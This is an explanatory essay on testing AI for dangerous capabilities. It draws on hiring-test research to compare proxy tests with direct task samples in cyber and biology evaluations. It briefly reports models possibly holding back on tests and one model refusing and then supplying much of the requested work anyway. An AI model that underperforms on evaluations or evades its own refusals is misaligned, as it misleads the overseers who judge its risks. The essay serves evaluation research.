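# Proxy Indicators and Direct Task Samples in Testing AI for Dangerous Capabilities

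## Signs and samples: two ways to infer what a system can do

Dangerous-capability testing aims to find out, before any harm occurs, whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. The usual concerns are biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI research that runs beyond human control. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these tests, and companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

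Many tests for dangerous capabilities are cheap to run. For example, a language model answers a few hundred multiple-choice questions about virology, and the testers treat its score as a hint of what it could contribute to a laboratory. This kind of test is a proxy, or sign, because the score indicates a capability but answering the questions is not part of the performance that people fear. Other tests, called task samples or just samples, cost much more because the system, or a person using it, has to carry out all or a representative part of the feared task. The terms come from psychologists who helped employers select job applicants and who faced the same choice between signs and samples for much of the twentieth century.

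### From mental testing to hiring

In *Mental Testing* (1949), Florence Goodenough, a psychologist who helped develop intelligence tests for children, distinguished tests used as signs from tests used as samples.

Two other psychologists, Wernimont and Campbell, applied the distinction to hiring in their 1968 article "Signs, Samples, and Criteria". Employers commonly gave applicants tests of general ability or personality and then checked whether the scores predicted good work. Wernimont and Campbell objected that this treated tests as "indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" (quoted in Smith 1991, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*), when tests could have been samples of the behavior itself. They advised employers to search an applicant's work history for concrete examples of what the job demands, and to use a work sample or simulation if they found none.

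The two kinds of test rest on different inferences. A firm that gives would-be programmers a logic puzzle assumes that the score reflects an underlying trait, reasoning ability, and that this trait produces good programs. Either assumption can be wrong. Guion (1979), in *Principles of Work Sample Testing*, illustrates the first problem with psychologists who measure the electrical resistance of the skin and say that they have measured emotion. A firm that has applicants write a small program assumes only that they will behave on the job much as they did in the test, because the two situations are alike. Wernimont and Campbell called this behavioral consistency.

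The reason a sample should predict better than a sign is not fully settled. Smith considers several explanations. Abilities may interact in a complex task, so that adding up separate aptitude scores misses something. A realistic task may reveal working habits that a written test doesn't measure. Or the sample may select people with more experience rather than more aptitude. That last possibility is a flaw for an employer who plans to train new staff. It matters less to someone testing an AI model for danger, who wants to know what the model can do now, regardless of how it gained the ability.

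A test that closely resembles a job can also fail to predict performance in it. Smith describes three tests for sewing-machine operators that were closely modeled on real shirt-making, but their scores had almost no relation to the operators' later earnings. Earnings may have been a poor measure of good work.

### What a validity coefficient measures

The criterion is the real performance that a tester wants to predict: for an employer, perhaps, how well a mechanic works a year after hiring. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe the standard study. The investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computes a correlation. That correlation is the validity coefficient. For test scores $X$ and criterion scores $Y$ it is

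$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{s_X\, s_Y}$$

where the covariance on top captures how far the two rise and fall together, and the standard deviations underneath capture how widely each one spreads. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the test score gives no help to a straight-line prediction.

A coefficient of 0.33 has a square of about 0.11, so a straight-line prediction from the test accounts for about 11% of the variance (the standard deviation squared, a measure of how much people differ) in job performance. The other 89% comes from everything the test doesn't measure, including errors in measuring the performance itself. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an applicant who beats 84% of the others on the test should on average perform at a level that beats about 63% of them on the job. An employer with a thousand applicants can still gain a good deal from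 a test that weak because small advantages add up over many hires, but a tester who has to judge one AI model can't rely on that averaging.

The second mismatch is that a correlation reflects how a test orders people or systems, while danger depends on the level of capability a system has reached. Guion imagines a welding test that every candidate does badly. Ranking the candidates is then of little use, and the important finding is that all of them fell below the standard. Testers of dangerous capabilities are mostly in this position, because a test could rank ten models perfectly without showing whether any of them has reached the dangerous level.

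Using a sign does not strictly require a theory of traits, but it does require a measured correlation between the test score and the outcome of interest. Cronbach and Meehl write that an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may use a block test if the score predicts something of interest. They add that a work sample is different because the behavior in the test may be an end in itself.

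### Four tests of one danger

AI researchers seem not to have adopted "sign" and "sample" as a pair of terms. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) comes close, contrasting "representative work samples" with "predictive proxies" and citing personnel research. It is about benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models), and its examples come from office work and software. Applying the distinction to dangerous capabilities is an analogy that needs to be tested against evidence.

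Suppose the worry is that a model could take over a company's computer network. Testers might approach that danger on four rungs.

| Test | What the model does | What the tester still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions | Answers questions about how attacks and defenses work | Knowledge turns into action |
| A single hacking puzzle | Finds a string of characters hidden behind one weakness | The model can find its own openings and join the steps together |
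| A simulated network | Works through a multi-step attack across several machines | Real networks, with their clutter and their defenders, resemble the simulation |
| A live network | Attacks working systems whose owner has agreed to the test | Other companies resemble this one, and do no better against a real attacker |

The questions are clearly a sign. The puzzle, which security specialists call a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), is harder to classify. It involves real hacking, so it samples one step of an attack. But someone has planted the weakness and promised that a solution exists, and an attacker on a company's network has no such assurance. The puzzle is therefore still largely a sign of whether a model could carry out a complete takeover. In the simulated network, or cyber range, the model works as an agent, acting over many steps with tools such as a command line. The task is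 end-to-end, so the model fails the whole task if it fails at any necessary step.

A hypothetical model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten necessary steps would complete all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), if the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. High puzzle scores can therefore overstate a model's ability to complete the whole task. They can also understate it, because an agent that retries or finds a way around a failed step may finish more often than this calculation suggests.

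Signs and samples differ in degree. Guion arranged test settings along a continuum, from artificial but highly controlled to realistic but uncontrolled, and each step toward realism gives up some control. If two models attack a live network in different weeks, for example, the network may have changed in between, so their results are not strictly comparable. Samples can also reflect general traits, as signs do. According to *Admission testing for higher education*, researchers often assume that sample-based tests draw on the same cognitive and other traits as the criterion, meaning the performance being predicted. Success in a cyber range will partly reflect general reasoning ability, just as a good quiz score does.

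A test may also look like a sample because its task is realistic, but be only a sign because its score records much less than the task requires. Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and found 13 in which a program could alter the data it had to handle faithfully and still pass every check. In one of them, which required archiving a ticketing system, a script uploaded a file containing only column headings, never contacted the system, and still passed all 14 checks.

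Inferring a trait from a score is less reliable for models than for people. *Position* (2025), a paper against using human tests on AI, argues that these tests were calibrated on human populations, so the same score need not imply the same trait in a language model. Someone who can answer hard questions about network security has usually spent years working on networks, but a model may just have read the answers. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that benchmarks suit cases where the benchmark's task is itself the goal, such as reading radiographs, but are worthless for inferring general intelligence from correct answers. That goes too far as an objection to every proxy, because the block test predicts without any claim about causes. But the correlation behind such a proxy has to be found among models, not human job applicants.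 A proxy should also add information beyond indicators of general capability, which *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) calls incremental validity. A hacking quiz that merely tracks how capable a model is overall adds very little.

### The model's performance or the user's

Whether a test counts as a sample depends on whose performance is at stake. If the concern is that a model will attack networks by itself, its run through a cyber range is a sample of the danger, but its answers to a quiz are not. If the concern is that a criminal with little training will ask the model for advice, the model's part is to answer questions, so a set of realistic questions comes close to sampling that part. But the criminal also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice, and only a test with human participants can measure how often people succeed at this.

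*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an actor's expertise, money and equipment to a ladder for reaching it. A state or an expert starts with much of the ladder already built, and AI can supply missing pieces. How much a model helps depends on who is using it. It may add almost nothing for an expert, who already has what it offers, or for a beginner who lacks too much else. This help is called uplift, meaning how much better people with AI perform than people without it. If 30% of novices complete a task with a model and 20% complete it without one, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The most trustworthy way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial (RCT), which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI.

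### When nobody may run the real thing

An employer can check a hiring test by hiring some applicants and comparing their scores with their performance a year later. Nobody may run the equivalent check for a dangerous capability. Using a model to attack a company without its consent would be a crime, and helping a volunteer make a pathogen could cause the catastrophe the test is meant to prevent. Even a test on a live network differs from a real attack, because the network's owner has consented and can stop it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive validity for AI as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. For the worst dangers, this mostly can't be measured. Real incidents provide a little evidence, but there is no test score for each attacker and no count of failed attempts.

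Testers have to rely on substitutes, and Cronbach and Meehl described two of them, content validity and construct validity. Content validity comes from defining the whole set of tasks that matter and drawing the test from it systematically. If the tasks are drawn at random, testers can use ordinary statistics to estimate the score on the tasks left out, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that this requires little theory about the underlying ability. But no one has a complete list of ways to attack a company to draw from. Construct validity is for cases where neither a criterion nor a set of tasks is fully adequate, so the investigator has to gather many kinds of evidence about the trait.

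Cronbach and Meehl thought a test could prove sound even if it was first checked against a poor criterion. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. Its readings later proved more regular than that sense, physics explained why, and the thermometer replaced sensation as the standard. AI testing has no comparable theory yet to explain its results, and many benchmarks also lack a basic case for their validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that slightly under half had neither evidence nor a stated rationale for construct validity. Some dangers lack even a proxy to validate. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

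Another substitute is to check the cheap proxy against a more direct sample and let the sample stand in for the criterion. This helps, but agreement does not pass down a chain by itself. Suppose that quiz scores correlate 0.7 with success in a cyber range, and that success in the range correlates 0.7 with success in real attacks. The correlation between the quiz and real attacks must then lie within

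$$0.7 \times 0.7 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)}$$

which runs from −0.02 to 1. Two respectable coefficients are compatible with a quiz that predicts nothing. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the general point that sound evidence for each link need not amount to evidence for the chain, because the studies may concern different systems, people or outcomes. Vendors of legal-research software, in one of Reynolds's examples, advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts) on the strength of how they had built them. A later evaluation measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

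It is harder to rule a dangerous capability out (conclude that a system lacks it) than to rule it in (conclude that the system has it). A model that takes over a realistic network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability, it may have held back, or its testers may not have brought out its full ability. The prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out a model's best performance are called elicitation. In an early example, METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that the best public models of the day seemed incapable of fairly basic steps toward replicating without human help, but warned that it had not yet fine-tuned them (trained them further) to fix their weaknesses. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's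 capabilities but not upper bounds.

An easily tested sign can still help rule out a danger. If a model cannot solve an easy puzzle, and taking over a network requires the ability to solve it, then the network is probably safe from that model for now. This inference holds only if that ability is a true precondition and the elicitation was thorough. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions, including the validity of proxy tasks and the adequacy of elicitation. They judged at the time that many of these assumptions could not be well justified.

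## What a century of hiring tests found

Hiring is the only field where researchers have repeatedly compared signs and samples against a measured criterion. Psychologists have correlated test scores with job performance since the first decade of the twentieth century. For a long time their results seemed contradictory. Schmidt and Hunter explain in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998) that the usual study covered only 40 to 70 employees, so chance alone could make a test look good at one firm and poor at the next. From the late 1970s researchers addressed this with meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

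The pooled evidence supports samples much less strongly than a single study can. In one study that Smith describes, Campion (1972) had maintenance mechanics at a food company install pulleys, repair a gearbox and align a motor. Their scores predicted how supervisors evaluated their work, while none of the written tests they took did so to a statistically significant degree.

### Estimates from 1984 to 2022

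For employers choosing among people who could already do the job, Hunter and Hunter (1984) put the validity of work samples at 0.54 and that of a combined test of mental and motor ability at 0.53. Smith also reports these results. Schmidt and Hunter kept the 0.54 and compared it with 0.51 for general mental ability and 0.48 for written tests of job knowledge. The studies usually measured job performance by a supervisor's rating. Even then, work samples had only a tiny lead over ability tests, and the 0.54 and 0.51 weren't strictly comparable, because Schmidt and Hunter had adjusted the ability figure upward for a distortion called range restriction but lacked the data to do the same for work samples.

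Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, reviewed the older literature, added newer studies, and found an average correlation well below Hunter and Hunter's 0.54. Their average was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for errors in measuring job performance. They also found serious flaws in the early work. Some studies had compared only the top and bottom thirds of a workforce, which inflates a correlation. In others, the person judging a worker's performance had also given the work-sample test or knew its result, and six coefficients of that kind averaged 0.69. Hunter and Hunter did not list the studies they used, so nobody can tell how much such flaws affected their 0.54.

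Two supervisors rating the same worker often disagree, and no test can predict the part of a rating that is noise. To allow for this measurement error, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, here the correlation between two supervisors' ratings. If that reliability is 0.60, a typical value, then 0.26 becomes $0.26/\sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.34$, close to what Roth and colleagues report.

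In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues revised the whole list. The new averages appear in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the American society of workplace psychologists.

| Test | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
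| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The figures for work samples and mental ability fell by almost the same amount, but for different reasons. The work-sample figure fell from 0.54 to 0.33 because the data changed. A different correction for range restriction doesn't explain the drop, since nobody had corrected the 0.54 for it, and Roth and colleagues had already reached 0.33. The mental ability figure fell because Sackett and colleagues corrected older data differently.

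### Range restriction

Suppose eight people apply for a job and take a test. The firm hires all of them and ranks their work a year later from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after a year | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Across all eight, the correlation between test scores and performance is 0.74. But a real firm might hire only the top four scorers and never learn how the others would have done. Among those four, the correlation is only 0.48. The test is just as good, but the data leave out the low scorers whose poor work would have shown its value.

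A statistician can estimate the missing part from how much the hiring narrowed the spread of scores. Let $U$ be the standard deviation among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. Here it is 2.29 divided by 1.12, or about 2.05. If the firm hired on the test alone, the corrected correlation is

$$r_c = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(U^2 - 1)}}$$

which comes to about 0.74 again. (Real data would rarely match so neatly.)

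Everyone in the dispute accepts the formula, but Sackett and colleagues object to where researchers applied it. In a predictive study, a firm tests applicants and measures their performance later, so it knows the spread of scores among both applicants and hires. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already work there. Most of those employees were hired through other means, such as interviews and references, so their scores on the new test may be spread nearly as widely as those of applicants. Meta-analysts had taken $U$ from predictive studies, the only ones that could supply it, and applied it to the whole pool of studies, about 80% of which were concurrent. If a concurrent study with no range restriction finds a correlation of 0.30, a correction with $U = 1.5$ raises it to 0.43.

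Sackett and colleagues therefore recommend making no correction unless there is sound evidence about the spread among applicants, and accepting that the result may be somewhat too low. Oh, Le and Roth replied by identifying conditions in which restriction does matter in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agree that such conditions exist but think they are rare, because the firm's original hiring method would have to correlate above about 0.70 with the new test, and the firm would have to have hired no more than about one applicant in ten. Another reply, *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, calls corrections based on the spreads reported in concurrent studies "wholly appropriate".

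Critics also point to older reviews in which concurrent and predictive studies produced about the same coefficients, which would be surprising if hiring had narrowed the range in only one kind of study. They also object, fairly, that making no correction assumes no restriction occurred. The case against one uniform correction is strong, but most of the studies did not record how the employees got their jobs, so the belief that restriction was usually small is a judgment.

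If the critics are right, the ability figure should move back up. The work-sample figure might rise too, because it still isn't corrected for range restriction, so it remains uncertain which is higher. But Sackett and colleagues cite a newer meta-analysis by Griebie and others, covering 113 studies from this century, that puts the corrected validity of mental ability at only 0.23. Griebie and colleagues suspect that manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, and that teamwork now makes up more of what employers count as good performance.

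### Job content and test format

Realism does not guarantee a better test. In the 2022 figures, work samples predicted job performance about as well as tests of general intelligence, with average correlations of 0.33 and 0.31. Job knowledge tests did better, averaging 0.40, although they are signs of ability and not samples of the work. An applicant who answers written questions about wiring a house, for example, does no wiring.

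Sackett and colleagues nevertheless read their results as support for samples. They count a structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, as a less direct way of sampling behavior, since applicants typically describe a time when they handled a particular situation. That label is debatable, but the tests at the top of the list all concern the particular job, whether the applicant does something, writes something or talks about it, and they tend to do better than tests of general ability or personality. A test's subject seems to matter more than whether taking the test resembles doing the work.

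Validity also varies widely around these averages. Structured interviews average 0.42, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of validities range from 0.18 to 0.66. Part of that spread probably comes from differences in how well people design and run the tests.

### Trained and untrained people, best and usual performance

An employer can give a welding test only to someone who can weld. According to Smith, Hunter and Hunter found that for entry-level jobs where training comes after hiring, ability tests had a validity of 0.53, against 0.44 for trying people out in the job. Work samples and job knowledge tests were useful only for people who already had the training. The 2022 revision does not change this point. Sackett and colleagues still regard mental ability as the best available predictor of success in long and expensive training, though nobody had yet re-examined those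 figures for the range-restriction problem.

Differences in effort also complicate the comparison between work samples and supervisor ratings. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, which is what they do over weeks and months. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson had 138 people do an Internet-search task under both conditions and found that motivation rose significantly under the maximum condition. A work sample lasts a few hours under observation, so it mostly captures maximum performance, while a supervisor's rating covers ordinary days as well. The two may correlate weakly in part because they measure different things. If so, the work sample is a better measure of ability than the correlation of 0.33 suggests.

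For dangerous capabilities the maximum is usually what matters. A person trying to misuse a model will not settle for its average attempt.

### The US military's hands-on tests

The most thorough attempt to check a proxy indicator against direct task samples began with a scoring error. From 1976 to 1980, the US military misscored its entrance examination, a set of multiple-choice tests called the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), and admitted about 250,000 people who would normally have failed. Congress wanted to know how this was affecting performance, but the Defense Department had no good answer. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), officials had largely assumed that the scores were related to job performance. Earlier studies had mainly compared ASVAB scores with training-school grades, which were themselves based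 largely on written tests.

The department responded with the Job Performance Measurement Project, which used work samples to check the ASVAB. The services were screening about a million young people a year for some 300,000 places, and most had never done the jobs, so work samples could not simply replace the entrance test. Instead, the researchers gave work samples to people who had been in a job for at least six months and looked at whether their entrance scores had predicted the results.

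Choosing the tasks took a lot of work. For each job, Army researchers began with about 800 tasks from official manuals and surveys of soldiers. Experts removed tasks that were obsolete or that first-term soldiers did not normally do, and the researchers removed rare ones, which left about 150. Fifteen experts then ranked these by their importance in a European war, grouped similar ones and estimated how many soldiers could do each. From this the researchers picked 30 tasks, 15 of them suitable for a hands-on test. The Air Force used its own surveys, and its questionnaire for jet engine mechanics had 559 questions about tasks alone, according to the National Academies' *The Development of Job Performance Measures*.

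The finished tests took between four and eight hours per person. A trained observer scored each step of a task as a pass or a fail, and a task could have from 10 to 150 steps. Sailors who ran ships' engines took their test in the engine room, where they had to respond to a loss of oil pressure. They had to touch each gauge they checked and say what they had found, so that the observer could score the step. Marine riflemen moved between 14 stations, out of sight and hearing of one another, and spent at most 30 minutes at each. Examiners who had been supervisors had to learn not to correct mistakes.

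The National Research Council puts the project's cost at almost $28 million by September 1989, with another $8 million expected. More than 15,000 troops supplied data. The project also tested cheaper measures as possible substitutes for the hands-on tests, and their correlations with hands-on scores varied widely.

| Cheaper measure | Correlation with the hands-on score |
|---|---|
| General aptitude score from the ASVAB, 23 jobs | 0.10 to 0.49, median 0.26 |
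| The same, corrected for range restriction | 0.13 to 0.67, median 0.38 |
| Written job knowledge test, Army, Navy and Marine jobs | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Interview about how to do the job's tasks, three Air Force jobs | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Job-specific ratings of performance, nine Army jobs | 0.18 to 0.28 |

These results fit the pattern from civilian hiring, where job-specific measures did better than general aptitude. The exception is the ratings, which matters because civilian studies usually use ratings of this sort as their criterion. The National Research Council suggests that ratings may also reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which a hands-on test leaves out. Ratings can therefore still be useful to an employer, but a test's validity depends heavily on how the researcher defines good performance.

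The same dependence appears within a single job. Among Marine riflemen, a general aptitude score correlated 0.51 with cross-country navigation, 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades. The aptitude test would have looked like a better predictor if the overall performance score had given more weight to navigation and less to shooting. In all 13 jobs where researchers could make the comparison, aptitude scores correlated more strongly with written tests of job knowledge than with hands-on performance, at least partly because the aptitude and knowledge tests were both multiple-choice.

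A gap between groups on a proxy test could also exaggerate the gap in their performance. The National Research Council reports that the average difference between Black and nonminority troops was 0.85 standard deviations on the aptitude test and 0.78 on the written job knowledge test, but only 0.36 on the hands-on test.

The National Research Council concluded that the median of 0.38 was high enough to justify using the ASVAB in setting enlistment standards, but modest enough to encourage a search for tests to add to it. The expensive samples had served as a check on the ASVAB without ever becoming part of recruitment. But even a full day of testing covered too few tasks, because the choice of tasks caused a good deal of measurement error, although observers agreed very closely on scores. The researchers had also designed the samples to rank people, so they avoided tasks that nearly everyone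 would pass or fail. As a result, the scores could show that one mechanic was better than another, but not whether either was competent.

### From recruits to AI models

The military's basic method should work for AI. Testers can build a few demanding task samples, run them alongside proxy tests, and keep the proxy tests whose scores track performance on the samples. The military could rely on its results for some time because next year's recruits would be much like this year's. AI testers would need to repeat the comparison as models change, because a developer may train the next model differently, perhaps on material that resembles the proxy tests.

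The hiring coefficients describe differences among people, so they do not imply that a written test would correlate 0.40 with performance among language models. The same statistical problems can also arise when testing models, however. A tester who compares only the leading models, all with high quiz scores, has the same problem as the firm that saw only its top four applicants.

Checking a test against something too similar can also mislead. Smith describes a review by Robertson and Kandola in which decision-making exercises had a median correlation of 0.75 with performance in an assessment center, which is itself a set of simulated work exercises. Robertson and Kandola warned that such a figure may show only that two similar tests give consistent results. A comparison of hacking puzzles with a simulated network could have the same problem.

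A modest correlation helps a recruiter more than a safety tester. In an invented example from the National Research Council, a test correlates 0.40 with job performance. Of 100 people with low scores, 47 turn out to be unacceptable workers, but 13 are above average or better. A recruiter can accept losing those 13, but clearing an AI model as harmless because of a low score could be a far more serious mistake.

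Testers also can't assume a model is performing at its best, whereas most soldiers will probably do their best for a few hours while an examiner watches. But testers can run a model through the same task hundreds of times, and they couldn't ask a sailor to repeat an engine-room task that often.

A model also needs no apprenticeship before it attempts a task, so testers can usually give it the work sample straight away, as an employer would with an experienced welder. The sample shows what the model can do now. Predicting what it could do after further training is more like judging untrained applicants, and a test of general ability may still help with that even when the model fails the sample.

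## Biology tests taken on a computer

Most of the evidence about whether AI could help people make biological weapons comes from tests on a computer, because laboratory trials, even harmless ones, need staff, equipment and volunteers. Some of these tests are sets of questions. Others have a model write a design or a program that a laboratory can then try out, which makes them closer to direct task samples.

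### Three question sets

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Publishing questions about making weapons would itself be dangerous, so they asked about closely related knowledge that isn't hazardous. They assumed that a model with this related knowledge probably has the dangerous knowledge too. But if a developer removes the most dangerous papers from a model's training data and leaves ordinary virology in, the model could keep a high WMDP score while having less of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues also used the questions to test unlearning, a way of removing knowledge from a trained model. A lower score after unlearning likewise may not mean that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

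LAB-Bench, another test set from 2024, covers the desk work of biological research, such as interpreting figures and finding errors in laboratory protocols. It resembles the job knowledge tests that predicted performance fairly well in hiring. But it covers biology in general, so a high score doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a good assistant for cancer researchers.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to the dangerous laboratory work that evaluators worry about. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built the test's 322 questions around practical problems in virology laboratories, especially failed experiments. Some questions include images, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn at the bench and seldom write down. The questions focus on methods that could be used for both medicine and harm, and leave out overtly hazardous material.

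Each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one and no false one. Blind guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. This all-or-nothing scoring also explains why experts average only about 22%. If a question had six statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 77% of the time would get about 21% of questions fully right ($0.77^6$), while someone who was right about 92% of the time would get 61%. A large gap in VCT scores can therefore reflect a smaller gap in knowledge.

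None of these tests involves physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a hands-on trial with 153 novices, points out that VCT and LAB-Bench do not capture manual skill or whether someone could carry out a procedure in a real laboratory. A test-taker answering a troubleshooting question also starts with the relevant facts and the knowledge that something is wrong, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice the problem and know which facts to report.

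### Scores in late 2026

In 2025 Götting and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists they tested on VCT, which they had developed, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tested 27 models on eight benchmarks and found that the top score on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold over about three years.

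Scores have kept rising. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The expert average is 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revised version that is harder to solve by shortcuts, so test-taking tricks are less likely to account for much of its original score.

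GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, scored modestly higher than earlier models on a companion test about especially dangerous human pathogens, but lower on tests of standard molecular biology methods and rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological capability.

Refusals make all these numbers harder to interpret. Many models decline questions that look dangerous, so SecureBio usually reports a refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions a model answered. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused more than 90% of the pathogen test but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. This comparison is close to meaningless, because the few questions a cautious model answers may differ from those it refuses.

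Models also sometimes give the answer after refusing. In some of SecureBio's longer tests, GPT-5.5 said it couldn't help, offered a safer alternative, and then produced much of what the original task required. Testers can partly avoid this problem by using a version of the model without safeguards, as SecureBio did for some of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. That gives a better measure of what the model can do, but not of what an ordinary user could get from it.

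### Novices with and without AI

A model's own score does not measure how much of its knowledge a beginner could use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") tasks, including VCT, LAB-Bench and some longer problems with time limits of up to 13 hours.

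Ten of the participants had backgrounds in fields such as English, philosophy or political science. Over two months they answered the shorter questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI so that each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to work either with or without AI, and most did a single long task. People in the AI condition could consult several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The control group could search the web but could not use AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

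The main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a ratio of about 3.4. The 4.16 figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. The improvement is large by either measure, but novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong overall.

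Results varied a good deal between task sets.

| Task set | Novices with web search only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments, a coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The last row shows the only one of the eight task sets on which AI brought no improvement. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so no one had to find it. If they are right, much of the models' help on such problems came from locating the relevant knowledge, and a novice who already has the right paper gains much less.

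Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On VCT, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The exception was molecular biology methods, where the experts averaged 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or colleagues. Experts with the same models might have done better than either group, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise no longer matters.

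The models often did better without the novices. On LAB-Bench they scored 60.5% alone, against 42.2% for novices using them, and on molecular biology methods they scored 49.2% against 25.3%. Participants evidently rejected or spoiled many correct answers. Most tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, on which novices with AI reached 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so this result is weak evidence for that view.

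Adding a model's score to an estimate of what novices know would therefore have overestimated uplift. Testing people directly avoids that mistake. The study does have weaknesses. Only ten people answered the shorter questions, everyone knew whether they had AI, and some participants had experience evaluating or prompting language models, which a typical novice lacks. The models are also more than a year old. Today's models contain more knowledge, though it isn't clear how much of the extra knowledge an inexperienced user can get from them.

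When participants with AI reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake on a quiz means one wrong answer, but in a laboratory it might waste weeks of work, or the person might discover the error when the experiment fails and go back to the model for help. The study can't show which would happen, because it measured uplift by scores on proxies.

### Which questions still tell models apart

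Once nearly every model answers a question correctly, asking it again reveals little. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human examinations, makes this idea exact. It estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each question, using the whole table of who answered what correctly. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

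$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, $a$, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. A badly worded question has a low $a$, because strong and weak test-takers do about equally well on it.

Suppose one model has an ability of 3 and a newer one has 4, and that $a$ is 1 for every question.

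| Question | Older model's chance | Newer model's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ($b = 0$) | 95% | 98% |
| Hard ($b = 3.5$) | 38% | 62% |
| Far too hard ($b = 8$) | 0.7% | 1.8% |

On a hundred easy questions, the two models would typically score 95 and 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a hundred hard questions, they would score about 38 and 62. The easy questions are saturated, and questions that are far too hard don't separate these models either, though they may separate later models.

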